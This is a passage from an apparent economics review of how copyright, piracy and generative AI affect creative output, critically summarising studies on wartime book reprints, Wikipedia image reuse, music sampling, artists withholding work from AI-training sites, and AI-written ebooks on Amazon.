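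Costs can also fall because revenue has fallen. Telang and Waldfogel contrast India with Hollywood, where the major studios' inflation-adjusted revenue more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2007, mainly because of home video and foreign sales, but their releases rose only from about 175 films a year to 205. They estimate the elasticity of releases with respect to revenue at roughly 0.05, though the method they used for India would give about 0.1. Much of the extra money probably went to stars and directors, and cinemas could show only a limited number of films.

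If so, a studio that loses revenue can pay its stars less and keep making films. Indian producers had less to cut, since even in 2010 they spent an average of about $0.4 million on a film, compared with around $12 million in the United States. An elasticity measured in one industry is therefore a poor guide to another that pays its talent very differently. It may not even hold for the same industry later. Telang and Waldfogel note that digital equipment has since made films much cheaper to produce, and that the number of independent American films has grown about tenfold.

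One reply is that what matters for policy is the combined effect of file-sharing and cheap distribution, because the internet brought both and no government could have had one without the other. If listeners ended up with more good music than before, legislators have little reason to worry about how much there might have been without piracy. Trying to suppress copying can also do harm. According to a Jotwell review of Waldfogel's 2012 article, making developers of copying technology liable for infringement helps copyright owners but may discourage innovators.

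This is a good reply to the claim that file-sharing ruined music. It is a less convincing reason to leave copyright protection weak, because the fall in revenue and the fall in recording costs were only partly linked. The French law raised iTunes sales without making recording software more expensive. Whatever recording costs, a government can still raise or lower output by choosing whether to enforce copyright.

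## Does copyright hold back new works that build on old ones?

Copyright holds back the use of old works. In most cases researchers have studied, people used a work more once they could copy it freely or buy it more cheaply. It is much less clear that they made more new works as a result.

The earlier comparisons were about copyright as a source of income, but copyright also burdens later creators. Giorcelli and Moser, whose opera study is the main evidence that copyright encourages new work, warn that this burden is especially damaging in fields where new work depends on access to old work.

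Creators can reuse old works more often without producing more new ones. Suppose musicians release 1,000 songs a year, 50 of which sample a recording from the 1920s. Copyright in the old recordings then expires, and a year later 100 new songs sample them. If the musicians behind the extra 50 songs would have hired a pianist had they been unable to sample, the total is still 1,000. If they would have released nothing, the total is now 1,050. A researcher who counts only samples can't tell these cases apart, because the count doubles in both.

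### German science books in wartime America

In July 1942 the US government confiscated the American copyrights in more than 100,000 German books. Under its Book Republication Program, American publishers could bid for six-month licences to print exact copies. After six months the rights went back to the government, which could license the book again, so no publisher had a lasting monopoly. *A Wartime Natural Experiment About Copyright* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that the government still collected royalties on the reprints, but the German owners didn't receive them.

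Biasi and Moser studied the programme's chemistry and mathematics books in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018). The average book had cost $43, or by their estimate about $1,360 in 2016 terms, and the American reprints cost 25 per cent less. Some prices fell much further. A set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry went from $2,000 to $400, according to *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018), a summary from the American economics research institute NBER.

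Biasi and Moser first compared how often English-language authors and other authors cited the same books. After 1942, citations by English-language authors rose by 80 per cent relative to the others. The war could have caused much of that gap by disrupting European universities, so they made the same comparison for similar Swiss books, which the programme could not cover because Switzerland was neutral. Subtracting the Swiss result left an increase of 67 per cent. The absolute numbers are small. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) gives the effect as 0.202 extra citations per book per year, so the average book went from about three English-language citations a decade to about five.

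Scientists at poorer institutions gained the most. Comparable Swiss books stayed mainly in a few wealthy libraries, such as those at Yale and Chicago, while the reprints spread much more widely. Citations also rose more among scientists within 25 miles of a library that held a reprint. Lower prices had a larger effect in mathematics than in chemistry, which would make sense if mathematicians need little besides the book while chemists also need a laboratory.

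The size of the price effect is less certain. Biasi and Moser estimate that each 10 per cent cut in price led to 46 per cent more citations. At that rate a 25 per cent cut should have more than doubled citations, but they estimate the whole effect at 67 per cent. American publishers also chose which books to reprint, presumably those they expected Americans to want, so some of these books might have gained readers anyway. Biasi and Moser reduce this selection problem by matching books on subject and earlier citations, though the matched sample has only 39 Swiss books to compare with 214 reprinted ones.

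The published version of *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser 2021) describes its outcome as "follow-on science, measured by citations". A citation shows that a new paper used an old book, but not that the paper would have gone unwritten without it. A mathematician in Ohio might have written just as many papers but cited a cheap German reprint instead of an expensive Swiss book. The method would count that switch twice, just as it double-counts composers who move between regions.

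The figures on doctorates come closer to measuring new work, because a PhD requires an original thesis. Places within 25 miles of a reprinted book produced almost 0.8 more mathematics PhDs a year after 1942 than before, and the increase was smaller farther away. But a university expanding its mathematics department will both buy more books and train more students, and Biasi and Moser accept that they cannot draw causal conclusions from where the libraries were. As another measure of use, they found 15 per cent more US patents that drew on the reprinted books.

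### A baseball magazine on Wikipedia

The wartime programme made books cheaper to read, but nobody needed permission to build on the ideas in them. In *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, Nagaraj (2017) studied a case where everyone could read the old work for free and only the right to copy it varied. In December 2008, Google Books put every past issue of the magazine *Baseball Digest* online with the publisher's consent. Under American law, copyright in issues from before 1964 lasted 28 years unless the publisher applied to renew it. The publisher never did, so those issues were in the public domain. Issues from 1964 onwards needed no application and stayed in copyright.

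Nagaraj counted how often Wikipedia pages cited the issues from each year between 1944 and 1984. Before Google put them online, Wikipedia cited hardly any of them. By 2012 the averages were very different:

| Wikipedia citations per year of issues, 2012 | 1944–1963, out of copyright | 1964–1984, in copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Text | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Total | 21.0 | 10.3 |

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so a Wikipedia editor can restate a 1970 magazine profile of a player in new words and cite it. Editors can't do the same with a photograph, so they used the older photographs freely but not the later ones, which were still under copyright.

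This contrast is also the best reason to believe that copyright caused the gap. If the older issues were simply more interesting, editors should have cited their text more often too. The break is sharp, with issues from 1963 gaining about 51 citations after 2008 and issues from 1964 only about 17.

Nagaraj writes in the summary that copyright reduced citations by "up to 135%", which can't be literally true, since a fall of 100 per cent would leave none. The figure comes from a regression that found 5.6 extra citations for the older issues, which are out of copyright. That is 135 per cent of an average that includes the years before 2009, when there were almost no citations. A logarithmic version, which Nagaraj recommends as more conservative, gives 32 per cent. In the 2012 totals, which are easier to interpret, issues in copyright had about half as many citations as the free ones. Putting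 the magazine online increased citations about as much as the lapse of copyright did, since even the protected issues went from almost none to ten.

Much of the gap opened around 2011, when some very active editors learned that the older photographs were free to use. The effect might be much smaller for a magazine on a subject with fewer devoted volunteers.

Wikipedia's readers seem to have benefited. Pages about players who began their careers before 1964 got about 20 extra views a month, or 20 per cent. This estimate is less reliable, because Nagaraj had little traffic data from before 2009. It is also no longer statistically significant when the regression allows for separate trends among more and less successful players.

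Nagaraj found more use of decades-old photographs and some improvement in the pages that used them. Text citations hardly differed, so there is no sign that free photographs led editors to write more.

### Samples, and songs whose copyright has expired

Sampling is closer to the creative work at issue in the AI dispute, because a musician puts part of an old recording into a new one. *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation* (Didwania, 2018) used an online database of sampling to track the use of early twentieth-century songs before and after they entered the public domain. Musicians used a song less than half as often while it was in copyright as they would have if it had been in the public domain. Didwania then repeated the calculation with false expiry dates 2, 5 and 10 years too early or too late. The results suggest that use changed as soon as copyright actually expired, so a gradual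 change in taste is an unlikely explanation.

This is strong evidence that copyright discourages reuse. But Didwania's count also rises when a musician chooses an unprotected song over a protected one, which doesn't increase the number of new songs.

Watson (2024), in *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, studied the opposite change, a 1991 US court ruling that strengthened copyright owners' control over samples. Hip-hop musicians then sampled less and drew on a narrower range of music, but a new song was about as likely as before to contain at least one sample. The most prominent artists, who were presumably the most lucrative to sue, changed their sampling the most. Chuck D has said that his group, Public Enemy, gave up its dense collages of recorded sound because fighting a claim cost too much.

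So the ruling changed how musicians made hip-hop, and perhaps made it less inventive. Watson measured what went into new songs, not how many songs people released. A count of albums treats one with two samples the same as one with fifty, although listeners may care a great deal about the difference.

Reuse can also bring the original creator more listeners. In *What is the Value of Re-use?*, Watson (2017) followed daily Spotify streams for 11,682 artists in 2015 and 2016. When another musician sampled or covered an artist's work, that artist's streams rose by 3 per cent on average. Little-known artists gained 6 per cent and stars gained nothing. The gain averaged 15 per cent for artists whom few people had sampled or covered before. Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2018) also found that sales of sampled songs rose, but they chose songs sampled in hits from *Billboard*'s year-end charts, and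 such hits bring a sampled song far more publicity than most samples do. Books may benefit similarly. Peukert cites research showing that the digital copies on Google Books can increase sales of printed books, especially less popular ones.

These results are evidence against the idea that every reuse costs the first creator money, but they are a poor guide to unpaid AI training. A listener who likes a sample can look up its source, but normally can't find the thousands of recordings behind an AI-generated song. Many of the sampled musicians had probably also been asked for permission and paid, and a copyright owner can refuse a sample that seems likely to hurt sales.

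### Why don't owners simply sell permission?

In principle, copyright need not prevent any worthwhile reuse. Liebowitz argues that an owner can charge each later creator a different price, because a creator who buys permission cannot easily resell it to another. The owner could then ask a film studio for a large fee and a student for a small one, and would have no reason to turn either away. He calls the topic complex and leaves it for another time.

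In practice, agreeing on a price takes time. Nagaraj tried several times to ask the publishers of *Baseball Digest* about licensing their old material and never got a reply. A volunteer who wants one photograph for a page about a minor player is unlikely to try.

Bulk licences avoid most of the trouble of getting permission. Watson and colleagues found many more re-releases of British recordings after their copyright expired, but no such increase on Spotify, which licenses whole catalogues at once. Amazon, which sold songs as individual downloads, did offer more of them after expiry. Automatic licences can work too. YouTube's software notifies copyright owners when a video contains their work, and they can block the video or earn money from it. According to Peukert, owners earned money from more than 90 per cent of the hundreds of millions of claims up to 2021. The trouble of getting permission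 may therefore explain much of the reuse that copyright prevents, and easier licensing could recover some of it without weakening copyright.

### Would freer AI training lead people to make more?

In the cases above, the people who gained access made the new works themselves, such as the mathematician who read the cheap book and the musician who sampled the free song. With AI training, the developer gains access. A novelist or illustrator benefits only if letting developers train without permission makes the tools better, cheaper or available sooner. For this to lead to more new works, people must then use the tools to make works they would not otherwise have made.

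Free training might make very little difference to the price of an AI tool. If licence fees would add £1 to a £20 monthly subscription, free training saves a novelist £12 a year. If a book costs her £12,000 to write, mostly the value of her time, that saving will rarely decide whether she writes it. Free training would matter much more if many owners refused permission or could not be found, and models became noticeably worse as a result. The unused baseball photographs are a small example of how that can happen. But none of these studies can show how much worse a model becomes when some works are missing from its training data.

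There is better evidence that AI tools help people who use them. Peukert cites studies in which generative AI made creators more productive and helped some of them produce unusually novel work, though the average work became less novel. These studies measure the effect of using AI at all. The benefit of free training is only the part of that effect that would disappear if developers had to pay for works or ask permission to use them, and nobody has measured that part.

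The wartime programme is the most encouraging precedent, because cheap books helped scientists at poorer institutions and may have helped more students to earn doctorates. A writer who can't afford an illustrator is in a similar position to those scientists. But cheap books helped mathematicians more than chemists, because books were most of what mathematicians lacked. AI tools will likewise lead to the most new work where creators lack something the tools can supply, such as drawing skill or a recording studio. They will do much less for a novelist whose main problem is finding readers, and may make that problem worse by producing competing novels. Unlike the reprinted books, AI models can produce new work, so where a model writes most of a book, a rise in the number of titles may not mean that people are writing more.

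None of these studies measures the possible harm from weaker protection, and neither do the counts of data-mining research. NBER's summary suggests that copyright gives scientists little incentive to publish anyway, and Nagaraj acknowledges having no estimate of how losing protection affects what a publisher produces next. The handbooks, photographs and songs in these studies already existed when access to them became freer, but AI developers also want new work, and its creators can respond to weaker protection by making less.

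## What did creators do when their work was used to train AI?

Artists who learned or suspected that a website was using their work for AI uploaded less of it there. Researchers report that uploads fell by roughly 20 to 50 per cent on three image-sharing sites. But these counts leave out pictures that artists make and don't upload, and some evidence suggests that artists were withholding work more than they were giving up making it.

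### Photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash is a large stock-photo site where photographers let people use their pictures for free. In August 2020 it released 25,000 nature-themed photos that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. Unsplash chose the photos itself.

Peukert and four colleagues compared photographers who had work in the set with those who had none. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a 2026 summary from Esade, the university of one of the five. Afterwards, photographers with work in the set were more likely to leave Unsplash and uploaded, on average, around 40 per cent fewer new images than the comparison group. Professionals, successful photographers and people with many images in the set reacted most strongly.

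This is the cleanest of the three tests because Unsplash had released the work of some photographers but not others. The public also had little access to AI image generators for the first two years, so AI pictures are very unlikely to have taken the photographers' audience in that period.

The main doubt is whether photographers in the set would have uploaded less anyway. A photographer with 2,000 pictures on Unsplash was more likely to be included than one with 20, and people who have just uploaded a great deal often slow down. The nature theme also favoured photographers who travel, and travel was difficult in late 2020. The groups behaved similarly before the release, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. On the other hand, photographers with nothing in the set could still have heard about the release and uploaded less, which would make the measured effect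 too small.

### Was the fall 40 per cent or 20 per cent?

In December 2025 Peukert told the European Parliament that uploads had fallen by roughly 20 per cent. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin 2024) reports that the 2024 draft gave 40 per cent, and Esade was still giving about 40 per cent in 2026, so the lower figure does not appear to be a revision. The appendix to Peukert's paper explains the difference. Its calculation starts from 2.90 uploads and subtracts 1.01 for the release and a further 0.41 for the period from August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar image generators became widely available.

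| Photographers with work in the set | Estimated uploads | Fall since the release | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 2.90 | | |
| After the release, before August 2022 | 1.90 | 35% | 35% |
| From August 2022 | 1.49 | 49% | 21% |

Peukert's 20 per cent is an estimate of only the further fall in uploads, from 1.90 to 1.49, once people could use image generators. The full effect of being in the training set was a reduction of 35 per cent at first and 49 per cent later, which is consistent with an average of about 40.

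The choice of figure matters because Peukert compares the 20 per cent figure with similar results from other picture sites, calls the agreement striking, and uses it in a model of copyright policy. The Unsplash effect is about twice as large when measured from the release, so the studies agree less closely than they appear.

The Unsplash study also estimates that new uploads would have halved if the site had released its whole catalogue. Nobody has observed such a release, and photographers in the set cut their uploads by 35 to 49 per cent, so the estimate depends on everyone else reacting at least as strongly. They might react less, because photographers may feel less aggrieved when Unsplash treats everyone alike than when it singles them out. They might also react more, since people with many images in the set cut back most and a full release would include all of each photographer's images.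 The estimate would also be too high if new photographers who joined knowing the terms filled some of the gap.

The pictures that people did upload became slightly more alike. The researchers estimate that, over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4 per cent and increased repetition by 2.5 per cent. Part of this effect came from a change in who was still contributing. Lin notes that the study measures similarity by keywords, so an unusual photograph of a mountain lake may count as a repeat of ordinary ones.

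### Digital artists on DeviantArt

DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest online art sites, launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. Every artwork on the site became available for training unless the artist opted out. Artists protested, and within two days DeviantArt announced that it would leave work out by default.

Lin followed 4,388 digital artists and 559 makers of jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts from January 2021 to December 2023. DeviantArt had featured work by all of them before 2021, and none had posted anything labelled as AI-made. After the launch, digital artists posted 21 per cent fewer works a month relative to the craft makers.

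The margin of error runs from a fall of 6 per cent to one of 34 per cent, and the result depends somewhat on the method. Lin prefers a regression designed for counts, because artists posted nothing in about 70 per cent of months. An ordinary regression gives a fall of 12 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Versions that limit the influence of extreme months or erratic artists give falls of 10 to 19 per cent. The true fall may be larger than any of these, since some artists had already deleted their accounts when Lin began collecting data.

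The 21 per cent compares digital artists with craft makers, whose photographs DeviantArt had also put into the training pool. The two groups differed mainly in how easily DreamUp could imitate their work, since it generates images and not physical objects. The study therefore measures the effect of being easy to imitate more than the effect of being in the training data. If both groups had posted less in protest, the comparison would not show that shared fall. The craft makers in fact posted slightly more after the launch, which accounts for part of the gap.

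The 21 per cent figure also leaves out artists who took up AI. Lin found that the 539 established digital artists who did so posted about 55 per cent more after the launch, though the margin of error is very wide. They had each been posting 5.3 works a month, compared with 1.4 for the digital artists who did not use AI. At those rates, the AI users added about 1,600 works a month, while the others posted about 1,300 fewer. The total from established digital artists therefore hardly changed, even though most of them were posting less.

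### An AI tool and an AI ban in China

On 6 March 2023 the Chinese site Lofter, where people share art, writing and photography, opened a tool that generated profile pictures from written descriptions. That day Lofter said it had trained the tool on open-source data, not on its users' work. Users protested anyway. Lofter withdrew the tool two days later and apologised twice that month.

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) found that creators became less active on Lofter after the tool's launch and more active on Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese illustration site that had banned AI-generated pictures on 22 February 2023. In a conference summary with the same title, Fu (2026) writes that the rise occurred "at least in the short term". According to Lin, a December 2023 draft put the fall on Lofter at 40 to 50 per cent and found that it continued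 after the tool was removed.

Each policy applied to everyone on the site, so the researchers had no unaffected users to compare at the time. Instead, they compared people who had been on the site for the same length of time. For example, they compared users who first posted eight months before Lofter's launch with users who had joined three to seven months before them and so reached the same stage before the launch. This accounts for people posting less as the novelty wears off, but it doesn't separate the launch from anything else that changed in spring 2023, when AI image tools were spreading well beyond Lofter.

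Huang and colleagues treat the two policies as independent experiments, but the policies came 12 days apart on competing sites in the same country. An artist with accounts on both could have moved new drawings from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom. Uploads would then fall on one site and rise on the other even if the artist drew as much as before.

Lofter is also a weaker test of AI training than the other two cases, because the site denied using its members' work. *When Adding is Subtracting*, a summary from the researchers' university, NYU Stern, accurately describes the research as a study of reactions to sites' policies on AI images and tools. The result suggests that artists will hold back work from a site that seems to favour AI, even if it says it has not trained on their pictures.

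### Did artists make less, or only share less?

Many of these artists also posted on Instagram. The number of pictures they posted there would probably have fallen if they were making fewer, but should have held steady or increased if they were only avoiding one site.

The Unsplash study found no significant change on Instagram. Lin tracked 1,467 DeviantArt artists with professional or business accounts on Instagram. Relative to the craft makers among them, the digital artists posted 24 per cent fewer works on DeviantArt and 6 per cent fewer on Instagram, though the Instagram decline is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lin concludes that the artists did not reduce their overall production.

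Lin's data are not precise enough to show whether the digital artists made fewer works or only posted fewer on DeviantArt. They had been posting about 1.6 works a month there, so a 24 per cent fall means about 0.4 fewer. If they never made those works, and would otherwise have posted all of them on Instagram too, their Instagram posts would have fallen by about 12 per cent from an average of about 3.3 a month. The margin of error around Lin's Instagram estimate runs from a fall of 18 per cent to a rise of 8 per cent, so it includes both that fall and no change.

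People may also make different pictures for different sites. A photographer might take a picture of a laptop on a tidy desk because Unsplash users want pictures like that, and never consider posting it on Instagram. If the photographer stops taking stock pictures, their Instagram account will look the same as before.

Withholding still seems the more likely explanation for most of the fall in uploads. Instagram posts did not clearly decline in either study, and an artist can stop uploading to one site in a day without changing how they work. The studies show a fall in uploads to particular sites, so Peukert goes too far in telling the European Parliament that creators who learn of AI training "reduce output afterwards".

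British photographers report withholding work too. The Association of Photographers surveyed its members in January 2026, and PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that they had an average of 9,000 images each on their websites, down from 14,000 a year earlier. (PhotoWorkout calls this a 46 per cent drop, but those averages imply 36 per cent.) The association attributes the decline to fear, which may be justified, that AI developers will copy the images without permission. These figures count only images displayed online, so they don't show whether photographers are making fewer.

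An artist who keeps a drawing off DeviantArt has still made it, and may show it to other people or sell it. But visitors to the site can't enjoy it, other artists can't learn from it there, and developers have less new human work to train on. Artists who withhold work could also eventually make less, because being seen is part of what makes a picture worth the effort. Lin asks whether posting less affects artists' later productivity, but doesn't answer the question.

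### Why did they hold work back?

Lost copyright income can't explain what happened on Unsplash, because the photographers were already giving their pictures away. Under the decision rule, they must have got less satisfaction from sharing their work, or expected to lose income elsewhere. None of the three studies measured a change in revenue, so they can't provide a supply elasticity.

The Unsplash researchers did not ask photographers for their reasons, as Esade acknowledges, so the motives have to be inferred from what the photographers did. Their behavior fits distrust of the site and fear of imitation better than a determination to keep all their work away from AI.

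The timing of complaints on DeviantArt suggests that artists were protesting the use of their work. The image generators Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had opened to the public between July and September 2022, but most DeviantArt artists did not complain until November, when they learned that the site had put their work into the training pool. Some closed their accounts or stopped posting to avoid what they saw as theft by AI. Other artists brought a class action against DeviantArt and two AI companies in January 2023. On Lofter, activity stayed low after the site removed the tool, which suggests that users no longer trusted Lofter and were not just reacting to the tool itself.

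The gap between digital artists and craft makers is some evidence that creators cut back because they feared imitation. If they had acted only out of anger at being included without consent, craft makers should have cut back too. DreamUp can produce three pictures within a minute for less than ten cents a prompt, and an image generator with enough training on one artist's work can copy that artist's style. On Unsplash, the fall deepened in August 2022, two years after the dataset's release, when image generators made it obvious what the photos could be used for. Some photographers may have learned only then that their work was in the dataset. Professionals' stronger reaction also fits a fear of imitation, since they have paid work to lose.

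There is less evidence that DeviantArt's artists had already lost their audience to AI. Lin found no clear change in views per work, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 37 per cent. In an ordinary regression, digital artists lost 22 per cent of their favourites and 13 per cent of their comments per work, which Lin attributes to a small number of hugely popular pieces. So the most popular artists may have been reacting to a real loss, while most others were probably acting on what they expected. Photographers have since reported losses of their own. In the same Association of Photographers survey, covered in Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, 58 per cent said they had already lost commissions to generative AI.

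Many creators also say they want control over how others use their work, whatever the effect on their income. In that survey, 85 per cent wanted AI companies to ask before using their images, and 90 per cent were not interested in licensing work for training. Members who feel strongly about AI were probably the most likely to reply, and some who reject licensing in general might accept it if offered a specific sum.

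The evidence from creators' behavior is more mixed. Photographers with work in the Unsplash set were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that excludes images from AI training. They may have wanted control over their work, but they may just as well have wanted money. DeviantArt's artists kept posting on Instagram, where others might copy their pictures for training. Peukert cites research on a very large image dataset in which only about 2% of rightsholders had opted out, though many of the others may not have known that they could.

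Artists also want recognition, and AI training normally gives them no credit. Even so, the wish for recognition seems to have kept many of them posting on DeviantArt, where companies look for artists and students build portfolios for art school. Lin found no clear rise in the proportion of artists who stopped posting altogether. On Instagram, the works that artists also posted to DeviantArt remained about as popular, relative to their Instagram-only works, as they had been before DreamUp. Artists who are angry with DeviantArt but still hope to find clients there have good reason to post fewer pictures, but not to hold back their best ones.

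## Did human output fall when AI-generated works entered the market?

Illustrators and photographers posted roughly 10 to 20 per cent fewer pictures made without AI after AI-generated pictures began to compete with theirs. Authors who were already publishing on Amazon did not release fewer books, even though more than half of the new ebooks there in 2025 contained AI text.

These findings come from three studies of competition. Each compares a market with AI works to one with few or none, so the studies can't show what would change if developers had to pay for training.

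### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On 3 October 2022 the company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of new comics were. A comic has to show the same character in the same clothes from panel to panel, and NovelAI changed small details from one image to the next.

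In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this difference to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had moved together until then. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists' (margin of error about 5 to 15 per cent).

Fewer than 0.5 per cent of these incumbent creators switched mainly to AI. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 per cent of the AI pictures. The newcomers who relied on AI averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for incumbents. At these rates, incumbents posted about 40,000 fewer pictures a month on Pixiv while the AI-using newcomers added about 115,000, so the total rose.

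The most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the least prolific half posted 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that beginners may have used AI for rough sketches. They also think earlier studies found larger falls because the researchers followed successful artists, as Lin did on DeviantArt.

The 10 per cent figure leaves out the output lost when artists stopped posting for good. The data cover each artist only from their first post to their last, so an illustrator who quit in October 2022 drops out of the comparison instead of counting as zero. If the launch made illustrators quit, the true fall was larger.

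Kim and colleagues also report a 14.3 per cent fall in posting among illustrators who regularly link to paid subscriptions or shops, compared with 9.4 per cent among the rest. A larger fall among artists with income to lose would fit the decision rule, but the 14.3 per cent is relative to comic artists who sell their work, and they posted about 12 per cent more after the launch, relative to other comic artists. On the same estimates, illustrators who sell their work kept up their posting slightly better than other illustrators did. The larger effect therefore depends on assuming that these illustrators would also have posted more without AI. The comic artists may have posted more for reasons that don't apply to illustrators, such as the return of large book fairs after the pandemic.

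The evidence that illustrators lost some of their audience is stronger. Viewers on Pixiv bookmark pictures to save them, and artists turn that attention into income by selling subscriptions, commissions and books. After the launch, each illustration received 28.5 to 32.4 per cent fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics.

Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art, and AI users favoured some series over others, posting many pictures of characters from the video game *Genshin Impact* and hardly any from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*. The estimates imply that if a series received half as many AI pictures each month as it used to receive illustrations, its illustrators lost about 45 per cent more of their bookmarks, and cut their uploads by about 7 per cent more, than illustrators of a series with no AI pictures. The result for bookmarks is very unlikely to be chance, but chance alone would produce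 a result for uploads that large about one time in thirteen.

The illustrators who faced the most AI pictures also changed what they drew. They less often used the descriptive tags that AI users favoured, and they drew characters from slightly more series.

Illustrators earn nothing directly from bookmarks. If bookmarks are treated as income anyway, a 30 per cent fall in bookmarks and a 10 per cent fall in uploads would imply a supply elasticity of about 0.3, which is within the range for Indian films. But some illustrators may have posted less in protest, as artists seem to have done on DeviantArt and Lofter.

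### Photographers in a stock-image marketplace

In December 2022 one of the largest stock-image marketplaces announced that it would accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them. The policy took full effect six months later. The marketplace still banned AI-generated news-style images that show real brands, because of worries about copyright.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) treats each of 1,841 search terms as a separate market. Terms such as "road rage" were open to AI pictures, while 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, were the comparison group. The data cover 3.28 million images by about 62,000 artists. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) reports revised estimates from a newer version of the study.

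| Change in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists posting images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction gives smaller increases, of 78 per cent for images and 39 per cent for sales, because it treats changes in logarithms as percentages. Waikar (2025) repeats those figures in Stanford's account of the research, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. Even the converted percentages are approximate. Goldberg and Lam added one to every count before taking logarithms to include months with no images, and this distorts percentages in small markets.

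About two-thirds of the fall in non-AI images came in the first six months after the announcement, when few AI images were on sale. Photographers may have cut back because they expected competition or resented the marketplace's decision to admit AI images. Some customers may also have begun to generate their own pictures of things like tennis balls, though a news site would still need a real photograph of a Starbucks. If customers did switch, part of the fall would reflect the spread of image generators rather than that decision. Goldberg and Lam think this is unlikely because total sales rose.

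The comparison may also double-count photographers who switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing branded shop fronts. A second version, designed to reduce such spillovers, gave broadly similar results.

It is less clear who left. The count of non-AI artists falls both when an artist stops selling pictures and when one switches entirely to AI. According to Waikar, Goldberg thinks "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." The evidence comes from a computer model, trained on earlier sales, that predicts from a picture's content whether it will sell. By this measure, the average quality of new non-AI images rose after the change, but only by 0.12 points from an average of 49.3. Sales of non-AI images became concentrated among fewer sellers, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of those who left had been selling a meaningful number of pictures.

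Non-AI images fell by about 17 per cent in markets that mainly show people and by 23 per cent in the others. A seller needs a signed release for any picture of a recognisable person, which may be harder to provide for an AI image that happens to resemble someone. According to the paper's introduction, niche markets are especially at risk, but non-AI images fell less in the smaller markets (13 per cent) than in the larger ones (25 per cent). Niche markets did gain more AI images.

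Buyers bought more pictures, and the ones they bought were slightly better by the sales-prediction measure. They did not pay less per picture, because the marketplace charges the same price for every one. The 2025 version also found that AI pictures added variety, but the 2026 version finds that they cluster closely together, which may limit their value. Neither version estimates how much buyers gained overall.

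Goldberg and Lam suggest that copyright could protect human work by making AI images more expensive to produce. They can't test this with their data, because the marketplace either admitted AI images or banned them, and the cost of training never changed.

### Ebooks on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied books over a longer period in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. Amazon released about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month in 2020 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, new travel books increased ninefold and self-help books fivefold, but literature and fiction grew by only about 30 per cent. Copyright registrations and ISBNs did not increase nearly as much, so most of the new titles are probably self-published.

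Amazon shows only the first and last pages of a long list of search results. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore picked ten accessible pages at random for each month in each of 30 categories, which gave them a sample of 331,360 titles to represent about 10 million. They gave more weight to titles from months and categories with more releases. For 48,193 of these books, they ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classed the whole preview as human. Only about 5 per cent of previews mixed AI and human text.

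Pangram found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. It is harder to know how much AI use it misses. It can't detect AI text that comes after the preview or AI help with plots or research, and it may not recognise AI text that an author has heavily rewritten. In an April 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45 per cent of authors said they used AI in their work, but Pangram found AI text in only about 10 per cent of recent books by established authors.

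Their yearly totals and AI shares imply these numbers of books:

| Year | New ebooks | With AI text | Without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | almost none | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

On these figures, people published more books without AI text in 2025 than in 2022. The dip in 2024 may not be real, because Amazon's search gave implausible totals for May of that year. The rise by 2025 is also uncertain, because if Pangram missed one in ten books with AI text, the true number of books without it in 2025 would be about 1.27 million, slightly below 2022.

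**How much did readers use them?**

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings to measure how much people used each book. In older data, ratings and estimated sales correlated at about 0.6 seven months after publication. Newer books have had less time to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel projected each book's total to six years after release.

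AI books received about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their star ratings were also 0.2 lower. In a separate sample that included more established authors, the gap in the number of ratings narrowed from 89 per cent for books released in 2023 to 78 per cent for those released in 2025.

Much of the gap reflects who uses AI. New authors use it more than established ones, and among established authors the less successful use it more. When the same author published books with and without AI text, the AI books received 35 per cent fewer ratings in 2023 and 29 per cent fewer in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the smaller difference to better technology, but the change is well within the margin of error.

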